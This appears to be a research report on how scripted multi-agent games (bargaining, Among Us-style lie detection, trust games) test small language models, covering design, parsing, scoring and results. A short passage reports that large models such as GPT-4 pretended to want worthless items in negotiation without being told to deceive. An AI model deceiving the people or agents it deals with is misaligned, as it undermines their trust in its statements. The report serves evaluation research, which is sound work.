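# Scripted multi-agent tests of negotiation, lie detection and trust in small language models

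## What do these tests measure, and which models count as small?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, a goal and a way to act. For example, the developer might tell it to sell a car for at least $9,000 and to answer each message with an offer or an acceptance. In a multi-agent test, the agent plays a game with at least one counterpart, which may be another language model, a person or an ordinary computer program, and the experimenter records how the game goes. In a scripted test, the experimenter fixes part of the encounter beforehand. Researchers use these games to study whether models can reach agreements, work out whom to believe and maintain a relationship that benefits both sides.

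The agents interact only through text. A control program writes the rules, the role and any private information into the first agent's prompt, reads the reply, checks that it contains a legal move and copies the public part into the next agent's prompt. This repeats until an agent accepts or walks away, or the rounds run out. One complete play is called an episode, or run. In the price-bargaining test in *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each move consists of a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price and a message in ordinary English. The decision and the price determine the outcome, and the message can affect it only by persuading the other agent.

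### Three tasks in miniature

Most of these games are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For instance, both might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, stress that what a choice means depends on the exact structure of the game. Defecting is rational if the players meet once, but not necessarily if they meet repeatedly.

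**Splitting goods.** Two agents, Ann and Ben, must divide two books, a hat and a ball. Ann's instructions give the hat 6 points, each book 2 and the ball nothing. Ben's give the ball 6, the hat 2 and each book 1. Neither sees the other's values. If Ann takes the hat, Ben takes the ball and each takes a book, they score 8 and 7 out of a possible 10. If Ann takes the hat and the ball and Ben takes the books, they score 6 and 2. The game tests whether agents find the trade that helps both, and how they divide the rest. Ann might also pretend to want the ball so that she can get something for giving it up. Elias, Liu and Wang, in *Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations*, describe large models such as GPT-4 pretending to want worthless items in a game of this type, without being told to deceive.

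*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests lie detection with a text version of the video game *Among Us*. Five players are on a spaceship, and the software secretly makes one of them a saboteur. One player might claim to have been repairing the engine with a crewmate, who reports having seen nobody. After some argument, everyone votes on whom to throw out. An honest player who guesses at random picks the saboteur one time in four. The honest players share a goal but don't know who shares it with them. The game therefore mostly tests whether a model can judge whom to believe, which is a precondition for cooperating with others without being easy to exploit.

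In a test of investing with a partner, one agent holds 10 coins and sends 4. The software triples them to 12, and the partner sends back 6 or keeps all 12 before the next round starts. The amounts sent and returned show whether an agent will risk a loss, whether its partner repays when it could keep everything, and whether either changes its behavior after being cheated.

Some tests combine these tasks. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same parties hold 20 separate negotiations, and some agents receive scores indicating how far to trust each of the others.

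### How much the experimenter fixes

In the strictest form of scripting, the experimenter fixes the counterpart's moves. The simplest version plays back a list of moves. Zhang and colleagues instead use software that randomly draws the counterpart's price limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) before each episode, then uses formulas to decide when it accepts, concedes or leaves. GPT-5.2 puts these decisions into words but cannot change them. Each of 13 models faced the same 1,800 episodes, with the same random draws. Researchers script the counterpart because, when two models bargain with each other, the score doesn't show whether a good result came from a skilful agent or a soft opponent. A known counterpart also lets them compute the best possible play against it, and the strongest of the 13 models attained about 77 percent of that optimum.

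A looser design fixes the roles and the story but has a language model play every party. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) reran a negotiation of this kind about building a sports complex. Six parties discuss five issues, each with three to five options, and each party has its own secret points for every option. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimum score, including the two with a veto. The software casts the votes, and only one party may propose the final deal, so the other five can influence the outcome only by persuading that party.

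A high score on this game is weak evidence of skill in communication, because the other parties may not be persuading the main negotiator. García and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 as main negotiators working alone, and in many scenarios they did about as well as when they could talk to the other parties. The public description names parties such as an environmental league and a tourism department, and a model can guess most of what they want from that.

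The loosest designs fix only the rules and the order of turns. Examples include *Among Us* and *The Traitors*, a simulation in which agents with persistent memories deceive and judge one another. *The Traitors* has been tried with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The players decide whom to accuse and what story to tell. This is closer to the behavior of interest, but two episodes may have very little in common, which makes models harder to compare.

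When models play both sides, the results also depend on which models are paired. In self-play, a model faces copies of itself, as in García and colleagues' game, where one model spoke for all six parties. Self-play can make a model that gives in easily look like a good negotiator, because two such copies will close nearly every deal. In cross-play, different models meet. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, an early comparison of six models, used both methods. It found that only closed models could complete the tasks, but that no longer holds, since several open-weight models finished every game in García and colleagues' study. It also found that even the strongest models sometimes lost to weaker ones.

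### What a cooperative-looking score can mix

The most common score in bargaining tests is the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement. A model that closes nine deals in ten may be good at the game (competence), willing to give up something for the other side's benefit (willingness), or inclined to accept any offer (agreeableness). In practice, a model can have one of these traits without the others, and a low deal rate is as ambiguous as a high one.

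Some failures in these tests are plainly failures of competence. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, the benchmark that García and colleagues replicated, requires agents to use tags to separate private planning from public statements. Qwen 2.5 1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) failed to complete six of its ten games. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model completed all ten but never produced a passing deal. In 48 percent of rounds, its agents proposed deals below their own minimum, which suggests confusion about their own interests more than ill will, so the deal rate alone could make the model look uncooperative.

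An observer could also mistake a formatting error for openness. Llama 3.1 8B got the structure of its answers wrong in 39 percent of cases, and such errors can show its private reasoning to the other agents. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes building small models into a phone app, lists similar errors, including translated field names and replies that break off halfway. When the software cannot read a reply as a valid move, researchers record a parse failure, which is not evidence about cooperation.

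Agreeableness is harder to detect because an agreeable model also closes many deals. In Zhang and colleagues' test, every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 93 percent of the possible deals. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 percent and captured 52 percent of the available gain, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer and captured 69 percent. Doubao may have been generous, bad at bargaining or too keen to finish, and the deal rate alone doesn't show which. A test can check for indiscriminate agreement by including episodes in which no price suits both sides and the right move is to leave. Almost all the models in Zhang and colleagues' test passed that check, so indiscriminate agreement doesn't explain their high deal rates. *PieArena* (2026) found that a small share of deals were worse for the model than walking away, about 5 percent for ERNIE-4.5, and suggests a bias towards closing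 as one plausible cause. These are large models, and the results may not hold for small ones.

GPT-4o-mini closed only 52 percent of the possible deals and none of the impossible ones. A fixed rule that gave up 1 percent of its remaining room at each offer captured 27 percent of the available gain, compared with 19 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The model hardly improved when the researchers told it the counterpart's hidden price limit, urgency and stance. They attribute 98 percent of its shortfall against the best possible play to failure to act on what it knew. These results indicate that it lacked competence but do not show that it was unwilling to deal.

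Measuring willingness requires a game in which giving brings no advantage. Chan and colleagues use the dictator game, where one party proposes a split and the other has to accept it. If the players will never meet again, a gift suggests some motive besides self-interest. In the standard ultimatum game, the receiver can refuse and leave both with nothing, so a generous offer may be self-interested. Even the simpler game works only if the story matches the intended payoffs, since we learn little from a choice to "defect" in a story that is not really a prisoner's dilemma. This match was hard to ensure. When Chan and colleagues had crowdworkers and a language model check whether scenarios fitted their intended game, the false positive rate reached 0.85 for the prisoner's dilemma.

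The prompt can also distort what a test measures. Jiang and Akçakır, in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, object that most studies of cooperative behaviour either look at cooperative language or tell the models to cooperate. Telling them to cooperate tests whether they follow instructions. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* uses a design that helps isolate the prompt's effect. Some agents get trust scores with only a general definition, while others also get advice on how to use them. In a control condition, every score stays at the neutral value of 0.5, so the scores carry no information and any gain must come from the advice.

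### Where "small" begins and ends

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) notes that "small" has no standard cut-off. *Less Is More* gives a typical limit of 3 billion parameters for models that run on a device. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets the limit at 7 billion, which it treats as the practical maximum for running a model locally. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) covers models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, with exceptions up to about 20 billion.

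Other definitions don't set a fixed parameter count. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's requests fast enough to be practical, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters. *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) quotes a definition that also sets a minimum, the smallest size at which a model can do the specialised task in question. The healthcare survey also mentions a relative definition, 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest models of the day, but that limit rises as the largest models grow. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, very roughly estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, and a model a hundredth that size would have 47 billion, too many for an ordinary laptop.

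García and colleagues define small models by behaviour, putting the boundary at about 10 billion parameters, below which models struggled to keep to the format and answer coherently. Structural errors that exposed private text affected 39 to 46 percent of answers from the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but only 0.4 percent from Phi-4, which has 14 billion. However, Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, is above the boundary and still failed eight games out of ten. Age and training matter along with size, and ten games per model on one benchmark are not enough to place a boundary precisely.

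In this report, a small language model is an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with up to about 15 billion parameters. This includes the 12- to 14-billion-parameter models just above García and colleagues' cutoff but excludes 27- to 32-billion-parameter models. At 16 bits each, 15 billion parameters take about 30 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take about 7.5 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory.

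Commercial models sold as "mini", "nano" or "Haiku" form a separate group because their makers do not publish their sizes. Sources differ on how they report the size of GPT-4o mini, which appears in many of these tests. García and colleagues list it at about 8 billion parameters, marked as an estimate, while *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) lists its size as unknown. According to *Mini but Mighty*, a news item from the model's release, OpenAI gave no details of the architecture and said only that the model was roughly the size of Llama 3 8B and two other commercial models.

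Outside estimates do not settle whether GPT-4o mini is small. Li infers a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall, and his 90 percent range extends about threefold in each direction. For an estimate of 8 billion parameters, that range would be about 2.5 to 26 billion, which falls on both sides of the limit used here. Results on GPT-4o mini are therefore evidence about a cheap commercial model that may or may not be small.

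### Why researchers test small models at all

The usual reason for using small models is that they are cheaper to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* puts the delay, energy and computation needed to serve a model with 7 billion parameters at 10 to 30 times less than for one with 70 to 175 billion. This position paper argues for small models and is hosted by the research arm of NVIDIA, which sells chips that run these models. It concedes that a large shared model may be easier to keep busy, which lowers the price of each answer. Small models also don't always use less energy. In García and colleagues' negotiation, one game took about 100 kilojoules with Qwen 2.5 7B, 800 with Llama 3.3 70B and 1,000 with Llama 3.1 8B.

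Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. A negotiating agent has access to its owner's lowest acceptable price, and if the model runs on the owner's machine, that number need not go to an outside company's server. Local models can also work offline.

Companies and researchers already propose small models for commercial bargaining. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 models, the smallest with 2.3 billion effective parameters, to act as sellers. *Agoran* (2025) tested several models as negotiators in an automated marketplace for mobile-network capacity. Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored below 2.5 on its measure of trustworthiness, against more than 4.8 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and the paper concludes that these Llama models do not suit high-stakes negotiation. Their proposals often fitted the negotiation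 goals well enough, but their reasoning was incoherent, and this lack of competence accounted for most of the low scores.

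## How is a scripted multi-agent test built?

An experimenter builds a scripted multi-agent test by choosing a game and its payoffs, deciding what each agent may know, picking a counterpart for the model and setting the number of rounds. The experimenter also needs software to convert written replies into moves and score those moves. Some choices that look like technical details can determine whether the model appears cooperative.

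In an invented example suite, two small models play three tasks. Model A has 8 billion parameters and Model B has 3 billion. The models and their results are fictional. Each model plays ten episodes per cell, where a cell is one combination of player, task and task version.

### The scenario and its payoffs

The three invented tasks are short versions of the games described earlier.

- **Bargaining.** The tested model has Ann's values (hat 6, each book 2, ball 0) and may make three offers. A program plays Ben (ball 6, hat 2, each book 1) and accepts any split that gives it at least 7 points. If it refuses all three offers, both sides score zero.
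- **Lie detection.** The tested model reads statements by four crew members, which the experimenter wrote beforehand. One of the four is lying, and the model has to name the liar.
- **Trust.** In each of five rounds the tested model receives 10 coins and may send some to a partner. Each coin sent becomes three. The partner is a program that promises to send back two of every three coins. It keeps this promise except in round 3, when it returns nothing.

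Before any model plays, the experimenter should work out what a sensible player would do, because a score has to be judged against the payoffs. In the bargaining task, the best split the tested model can get the program to accept gives it the hat and one book, worth 8 points. In the trust task, a player who never sends any coins ends with 50, and one who always sends all 10 ends with 80, so trusting this partner is the better choice despite the broken promise.

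Some scripted partners return a fixed amount, so sending them more doesn't always bring more back. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and two larger models play the sender with a $10 endowment. The programmed partners returned $1, $3 or $5, or whatever they had if that was less. Sending more than $2 brings back nothing extra from any of them, so a model that cuts its transfers may simply have worked out that the returns are fixed. This design suited the study, which tested whether models could predict their own behaviour, but transfers to such partners would be a poor measure of trust.

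### The prompt

In the invented trust task, Model A might receive this prompt in round 4:

> You are playing an investment game with a partner. There are 5 rounds. In each round you receive 10 coins and may send any number of them to your partner. Each coin you send becomes three, and your partner decides how many to send back. In round 1 you sent 4 and got back 8, in round 2 you sent 6 and got back 12, and in round 3 you sent 6 and got back 0. This is round 4. Your partner writes, "I will send back two of every three coins." Try to finish with as many coins as you can. Give your reason in one sentence, then end with a line that contains only the word SEND and a whole number from 0 to 10.

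The instruction to finish with as many coins as possible makes this a test of skill at earning coins. Without that instruction, the model would have to choose its own goal, and the amounts it sent would be a better measure of its willingness to give.

The names of the moves can also influence the choice, since "cooperate" sounds like the right thing to do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) avoids this by naming the moves with neutral letters, such as J and F, and shuffling their order. It tests 25 models on 38 games. Most of the models are large or commercial, and Ministral 14B is the only one known to fall within this report's size limit for small models.

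Some experimenters also assign the model a character. Mannekote and colleagues gave each sender an age, an education, political views and a personality, and told it to act accordingly. This is useful for simulating people, but makes it harder to distinguish the model's own tendencies from its acting. Even the layout of a character description can affect the results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points when they turned a short paragraph into a bulleted list.

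### The counterpart

Researchers have borrowed a standard set of fixed counterparts from the study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore what the other player does. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, then always defects. *Random* cooperates or defects with equal probability each round.

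Suppose a tested model cooperates twice, defects once and then cooperates twice more. Both sides choose at the same time, so a counterpart can react to a move only in the next round. The table shows each counterpart's moves (C for cooperate, D for defect) and the tested model's total. Under the payoffs given earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

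| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Model's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested model** | C | C | D | C | C | |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | 17 |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | 14 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | 11 |
| Random (one possible draw) | C | D | D | C | D | 7 |

The same five moves can earn from 1 to 17 points, depending on the counterpart's moves. If each model met a different counterpart, the scores would mostly reflect luck in the draw. Affonso includes 13 fixed strategies in his prisoner's dilemma games so that every tested model meets the same stimulus. Each strategy follows the same rule against every model, but its moves can differ. Tit-for-tat, for example, responds very differently to a friendly model and a hostile one. Only counterparts that ignore the other player can present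 identical moves to every model, and Random does so only if the experimenter reuses the same coin tosses.

The table also shows that always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger behave the same way until the tested model defects, so a model that never defects can't tell which of them it is facing. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, saw this effect in a small model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They used the five counterparts in the table and asked the model a multiple-choice question about which one it was playing. Against grim trigger, the model's average probability for the right answer stayed below 0.3 throughout the game.

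The mix of counterparts also affects the results. Defecting every time scores highest against always cooperate, always defect and random, while tit-for-tat and a grim trigger that has not been set off reward cooperation if the game is likely to last. A model that tends to defect will therefore seem skilled against three of the five. The model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested identified the random player only 26 percent of the time, yet it put an average probability of 87 percent on the best move against that player, compared with 35 percent against tit-for-tat.

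A very weak opponent can inflate every other player's score. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran poker games between six language models, all large or commercial. The best model won about 32 chips per hand. When the researchers added two simple programs to the table, one of which bet everything whenever it could, all six models won between 400 and 700 chips per hand, and almost all of those chips came from that program.

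### Turn order, rounds and memory

In a game with simultaneous moves, the control program collects both replies before it reveals either. In games with alternating moves, the experimenter has to either let the same player move first in every episode or balance the order across episodes. The invented lie-detection task shuffles the order of the four statements, so a model gains nothing by always accusing the last speaker.

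The number of rounds, and whether the model knows it, can change which move is best. If both players know that round 10 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because the other cannot retaliate later. That leaves no reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Affonso told his models how many rounds there would be. Gemini 3 Pro, a large commercial model, cooperated 54 percent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. This drop might not have occurred if the model had not known which round was last.

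A common alternative is to give the chance that the game continues after each round. Suppose this chance is 70 percent and the counterpart plays tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above, a player who always cooperates has an expected total of 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 points. One who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7.3. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, yields 9.8, slightly less than always cooperating. If the chance of another round falls to 60 percent, alternating yields 7.8 points and always cooperating yields 7.5.

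Yue and colleagues varied this chance from 70 to 95 percent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they call a trust game. The models' ranking changed noticeably, so a ranking from one setting may not hold for another.

The prompt should also describe the game's length accurately. The prompt that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used gave a 70 percent chance of another round, but every game ran for 30 rounds. Under the stated odds, a game would last about three rounds on average, and the chance of reaching the thirtieth would be about 1 in 30,000.

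A language model has no record of earlier rounds unless the control program includes them in the prompt. Affonso included the full history, while Tirapongprasert and colleagues included only the ten most recent rounds. The shorter window saves space but can hide the cause of the counterpart's behaviour. If the model defects against grim trigger in round 3, the prompt no longer includes that move by round 14. It shows only the counterpart's ten defections in a row, which always defect would also have produced. No game in the invented suite lasts more than five rounds, so the prompt can include the full history.

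### From reply to move

In response to the prompt above, Model A might write that its partner kept everything last time, so it will risk only a little, and end with the line "SEND 2". A program called a parser finds the word SEND and a number in the last line, and checks that the number is a whole one between 0 and 10. The control program then triples the 2 coins to 6, the partner returns 4, and Model A ends the round with 12.

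A parser can misread a clear answer. If Model A had written "SEND 2 of my 10 coins", a parser that takes the last number in the reply would have recorded a transfer of 10. Tirapongprasert and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring a final line with fixed wording. Affonso's parser searched the reply for the letter that stood for each move. Such a search needs a rule for replies that discuss both moves before choosing one.

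The required format also determines whether the model may reason before it answers. Yue and colleagues asked for a single word, COOPERATE or DEFECT. Tirapongprasert and colleagues let their model think at length, and also measured what it would have chosen if forced to answer at once. Against tit-for-tat, its average probability of cooperating fell from 71 percent before reasoning to 35 percent after. Against an opponent that always cooperated, it fell from 73 to 17 percent. A test that demanded immediate answers could have made this model look fairly cooperative, although a model trained to reason first may perform worse when it can't.

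**Unreadable replies.** Sometimes the parser finds no legal move, for example because the model wrote that it would send "2 or 3 coins". The experimenter then has three main options:

- ask again
- leave the reply or the whole game out of the results
- substitute a default move.

When a model gave an invalid reply, Ye and colleagues asked once more and counted a second invalid reply as a defection. In Yue and colleagues' poker games, a second invalid reply led to an automatic fold. Affonso excluded the trial, and reports doing so in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

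With so few failures, the rule hardly matters, but it matters a great deal for small models, which can fail far more often. In García and colleagues' negotiation game, Llama 3.1 8B made structural errors in 39 percent of its answers. Suppose that a model cooperates in 60 percent of its readable replies and that 20 percent of all its replies are unreadable. Its cooperation rate is 60 percent if the experimenter drops the unreadable replies, but 48 percent if the experimenter counts them as defections. In the second case, the model seems less cooperative only because it is worse at following the format.

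Dropping whole games also has drawbacks. If 5 percent of replies fail independently, about 40 percent of ten-round games will contain at least one failure, and the remaining games may be the ones that were easiest for the model. In the invented suite, the control program prompts the model again once, with a reminder of the format. If the second reply also fails in the trust task, the program sends zero coins so that the game can continue, but it leaves the round out of the average amount sent and reports the number of failures separately.

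**Temperature** is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Ye and colleagues used 0.3 and Affonso used 1.0, while Mannekote and colleagues used 0.05 so that others could replicate their results. For a one-word answer, temperature *T* raises the odds between two words to the power 1/*T*. A model that would cooperate 60 percent of the time at temperature 1.0, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, would cooperate 79 percent of the time at 0.3 and almost always at 0.05. The choice of temperature could therefore make the same model look either undecided or firmly cooperative.

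Low temperatures also make repeated episodes less informative. If the counterpart and the prompt are fixed and the model's responses hardly vary, ten episodes may be nearly identical. The invented suite therefore uses a temperature of 1.0.

### Scoring by formula or by another model

Most of the games described here need only arithmetic to score. The cooperation rate is the number of cooperative moves divided by the number of rounds. Calculating it separately for rounds after the counterpart cooperated and rounds after it defected shows how much a model responds to the other side's behavior. In Affonso's data, Ministral 14B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar overall rates, 38 and 40 percent, but Haiku responded much more sharply to its counterpart. Haiku cooperated 69 percent of the time after the counterpart had cooperated and 5 percent after it had defected, compared with 48 and 24 percent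 for Ministral.

Researchers often use another language model to judge what a formula can't easily measure, such as whether an argument was honest or an apology was convincing. In the invented suite, a judge might decide whether Model A pretended to want the ball.

The score depends partly on the judge. In one of Yue and colleagues' tasks, a model rebuilt a web page from a vague description by asking yes-or-no questions, and a judge model scored the result. Grok-4.1-fast scored 57 with one judge and 31 with another. Some of that difference may come from the task itself, because the researchers also changed the model that wrote the description. The ranking of the tested models stayed broadly the same, but Grok-4.1-fast's lead over DeepSeek-v3.2 shrank from almost 3 points to less than half a point.

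In that task, and in the puzzles Yue and colleagues used, the judge also answered the player's questions. A wrong answer could mislead the player, so the judge's errors affected the play as well as the scoring.

A judge model may also score an answer higher because it comes first, is longer or resembles the judge's own text, and in a negotiation it may score politeness as cooperation. An experimenter can check for these problems by swapping the order of the answers, comparing answers of equal length and using a judge from a different developer. It also helps to have people mark a sample of the same transcripts without knowing which model wrote them.

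### Baselines and the score sheet

A score means little without something to compare it with. The invented suite includes a random player, which picks any legal move with equal probability, and a rule-based player with one simple rule for each task:

- In bargaining, it begins by asking for everything and gives up its least valuable remaining item after each refusal.
- In lie detection, it accuses the speaker whose statement conflicts with the most others.
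- In the trust task, it sends 10 coins, or 5 if the partner has just kept everything.

Both models also play a version without communication. Here the program no longer explains its refusals in the bargaining task, the crew members' statements disappear from the lie-detection task and the partner in the trust task makes no promise. The fictional score sheet looks like this, with long-run averages for the random player:

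| Player | Deals (of 10) | Points per bargain | Liars named (of 10) | Coins sent per round | Coins at end | Unreadable trust rounds (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 5.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 61 | 0 |
| Model B | 10 | 3.0 | 3 | 7.0 | 69 | 5 |
| Random player | 8 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 65 | 0 |
| Rule-based player | 10 | 8.0 | 7 | 9.0 | 75 | 0 |
| Model A, no communication | 7 | 4.4 | 2 | 4.0 | 60 | 0 |
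| Model B, no communication | 9 | 3.2 | 2 | 7.0 | 69 | 5 |

Model B closed every deal, but the random player closes eight in ten because Ben's program accepts 5 of the 12 possible splits and the player has three attempts. Model B also earned no more points than random play would, so its perfect deal rate is not evidence of skill. Model A did better than chance but worse than the rule, which gets the best possible result every time. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can make concessions in a sensible order.

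In the lie-detection task, the version without statements is a check for leaks. A model that still named the liar more often than chance would be using an unintended clue, such as a name the experimenter always gave the liar. Yue and colleagues made a similar check on their 46 puzzles. None of their six models solved any of the puzzles without asking questions, which suggests that the models did not already know the answers. In negotiation, comparing scores with and without talking shows how much talking affects them. In García and colleagues' game, it often had very little effect.

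Model B ended the trust test with more coins than Model A. But suppose the records show that it sent about 7 coins in every round, including the one after the broken promise. In that case, it did well because this partner cheats only once. Against a partner that always keeps everything, sending 7 coins a round would leave it with 15 coins, compared with 50 for a player that sends nothing. The suite needs a second partner of that kind to test whether Model B is good at trusting. Ten episodes per cell are also too few to draw conclusions from the smaller gaps in the table.

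Real models do not always beat simple rules. Yue and colleagues tested six large or commercial models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and only Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini earned more per round than both tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

### The log

A good log records everything needed to recalculate the scores: the exact model version, the full prompt and reply, the parsed move, the temperature, the payoffs, and any retries or failures. For round 4 of Model A's trust game, the log would include the prompt and reply quoted above, the parsed move of 2, the 4 coins returned, and the balance of 12. Another researcher can then apply a different parser to the saved replies, or recount the unreadable ones, without running the models again.

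Affonso stored each game in a separate file with most of these details and published the data. The files also let him resume after an interruption without paying for the same game twice. His study cost $1,950, and a game with Ministral 14B cost about half a cent.

Detailed records also let readers notice missing games. Affonso reports 54,560 trials from the part of his study in which 16 mostly cheaper models played one another, but his counts for those models add up to 47,969. The counts range from 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Unreadable replies, at under 1 percent, are too rare to explain the gap. Anyone comparing these models would want to check the published files to see which games are missing, since a model that played fewer of the harder games could have an unfair advantage.

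## Can small models negotiate a good deal?

Most studies of small models as negotiators take an existing model, give it instructions and let it bargain (a prompted model). A few studies from 2026 first have the model practise thousands of negotiations and adjust its parameters after each batch (a trained model). Prompted small models have mostly done badly, often because they couldn't keep to the format of the game. Training made them better, in some games by a lot, but the improvement did not always carry over to other games or opponents.

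### How to score a deal

Most negotiation tests score a deal with a weighted sum. Each party has a weight for every issue, and that party's weights add up to 1. Each way of settling an issue has a value between 0 (the worst for that party) and 1 (the best). The software multiplies the value of each agreed settlement by the issue's weight, then adds up the results to get the party's utility.

Suppose a seller and a buyer have to agree on a price and a delivery date, and want opposite things on both. The seller gives price a weight of 0.7 and the date a weight of 0.3, and the buyer does the reverse. If they meet halfway on both issues, each scores 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the seller gets its best price and the buyer gets its best date, each scores 0.7.

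| Deal | Seller | Buyer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Seller gets its price, buyer gets its date | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Buyer gets its price, seller gets its date | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Buyer gets both | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sum measures joint gain, the total value the two sides created. A negotiator can therefore be good at finding the swap that raises the sum, at claiming a large part of it, or both.

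The walk-away value is what a party has if the talks fail, such as an offer from another buyer. If the seller's walk-away value is 0.4, the swap leaves it 0.3 better off than no deal, and meeting halfway leaves it 0.1 better off. Giving the buyer everything leaves it 0.4 worse off, so the seller should refuse that deal.

All four rows of the table count equally toward the deal rate. A seller that accepts whatever the buyer offers might close ten deals out of ten, with an average utility of 0.3. Another might hold out for the swap, close eight deals at 0.7 and fall back on its walk-away value of 0.4 in the other two. The second seller averages 0.64, more than twice as much, but its deal rate is lower.

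Average scores also depend on how a test counts failed talks. If they count as zero, the stubborn seller's average falls to 0.56, and if they count as −0.3, it falls to 0.5. The studies below use different rules for this, so their scores are not comparable.

### The benchmarks of 2023 and 2024

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson and colleagues gave pairs of models one or two issues to settle, such as the rent for a flat. In each of up to ten rounds, each model wrote a private note and then a public message. If the two sides left any issue open, both scored zero. Every model played both roles and both starting positions, because going first can be an advantage.

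To enter the main test, a model had to reach at least one agreement in ten single-issue games against itself. Meta's Llama 2 models, the only open-weight ones, failed. Among the models that passed, GPT-4 followed instructions best but reached agreement in only 28 percent of its games against itself, compared with 61 percent for Claude 2.

Self-play over a single issue measures little more than the deal rate. When two copies of a model divide a fixed amount, and each plays both sides, the average score per deal must be 0.5. Google's chat-bison agreed in 35 percent of such games and scored 0.18 overall, about half its agreement rate. Testing whether a model bargains well requires several issues or a different opponent.

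Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) used more issues and more parties in the six-party game about a sports complex. GPT-4 ended 81 percent of its games with a deal that at least five parties could accept, compared with 57 percent for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers also tried models with fewer than 8 billion parameters but left them out of the results because these models did not follow the rules of the game. García and colleagues point out that the paper gives no details of how the models failed.

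### What went wrong when others repeated the six-party game

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam have since rerun the game with more open-weight models, all prompted. García and colleagues played ten games with each model, and Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, played twenty. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal that at least five parties could accept.

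| Player | García and colleagues | Carrasco Pollo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30 | not tested |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not tested | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | not tested | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | not tested |
| Ministral 8B | not tested | 25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8 of 10 games failed | 30 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-4o mini (size undisclosed) | 80 | 55 |
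| Simple rule, no language model | not tested | 63 |

Larger models usually did better. In the 2026 replication, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 95 percent, and all six parties could accept the deal in 55 percent of its games.

**Missing tags** caused many of the small models' failures. Qwen 2.5 1.5B often wrote "ANSWER" between asterisks instead of using the required tag, left out the tag around the proposed deal, or invented its own tag. The software then couldn't find a deal to score.

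**Monologues** were the other main cause. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B sometimes produced irrelevant talk addressed to nobody, or random words and characters. This text stayed in the conversation history, so every later turn took more computing power.

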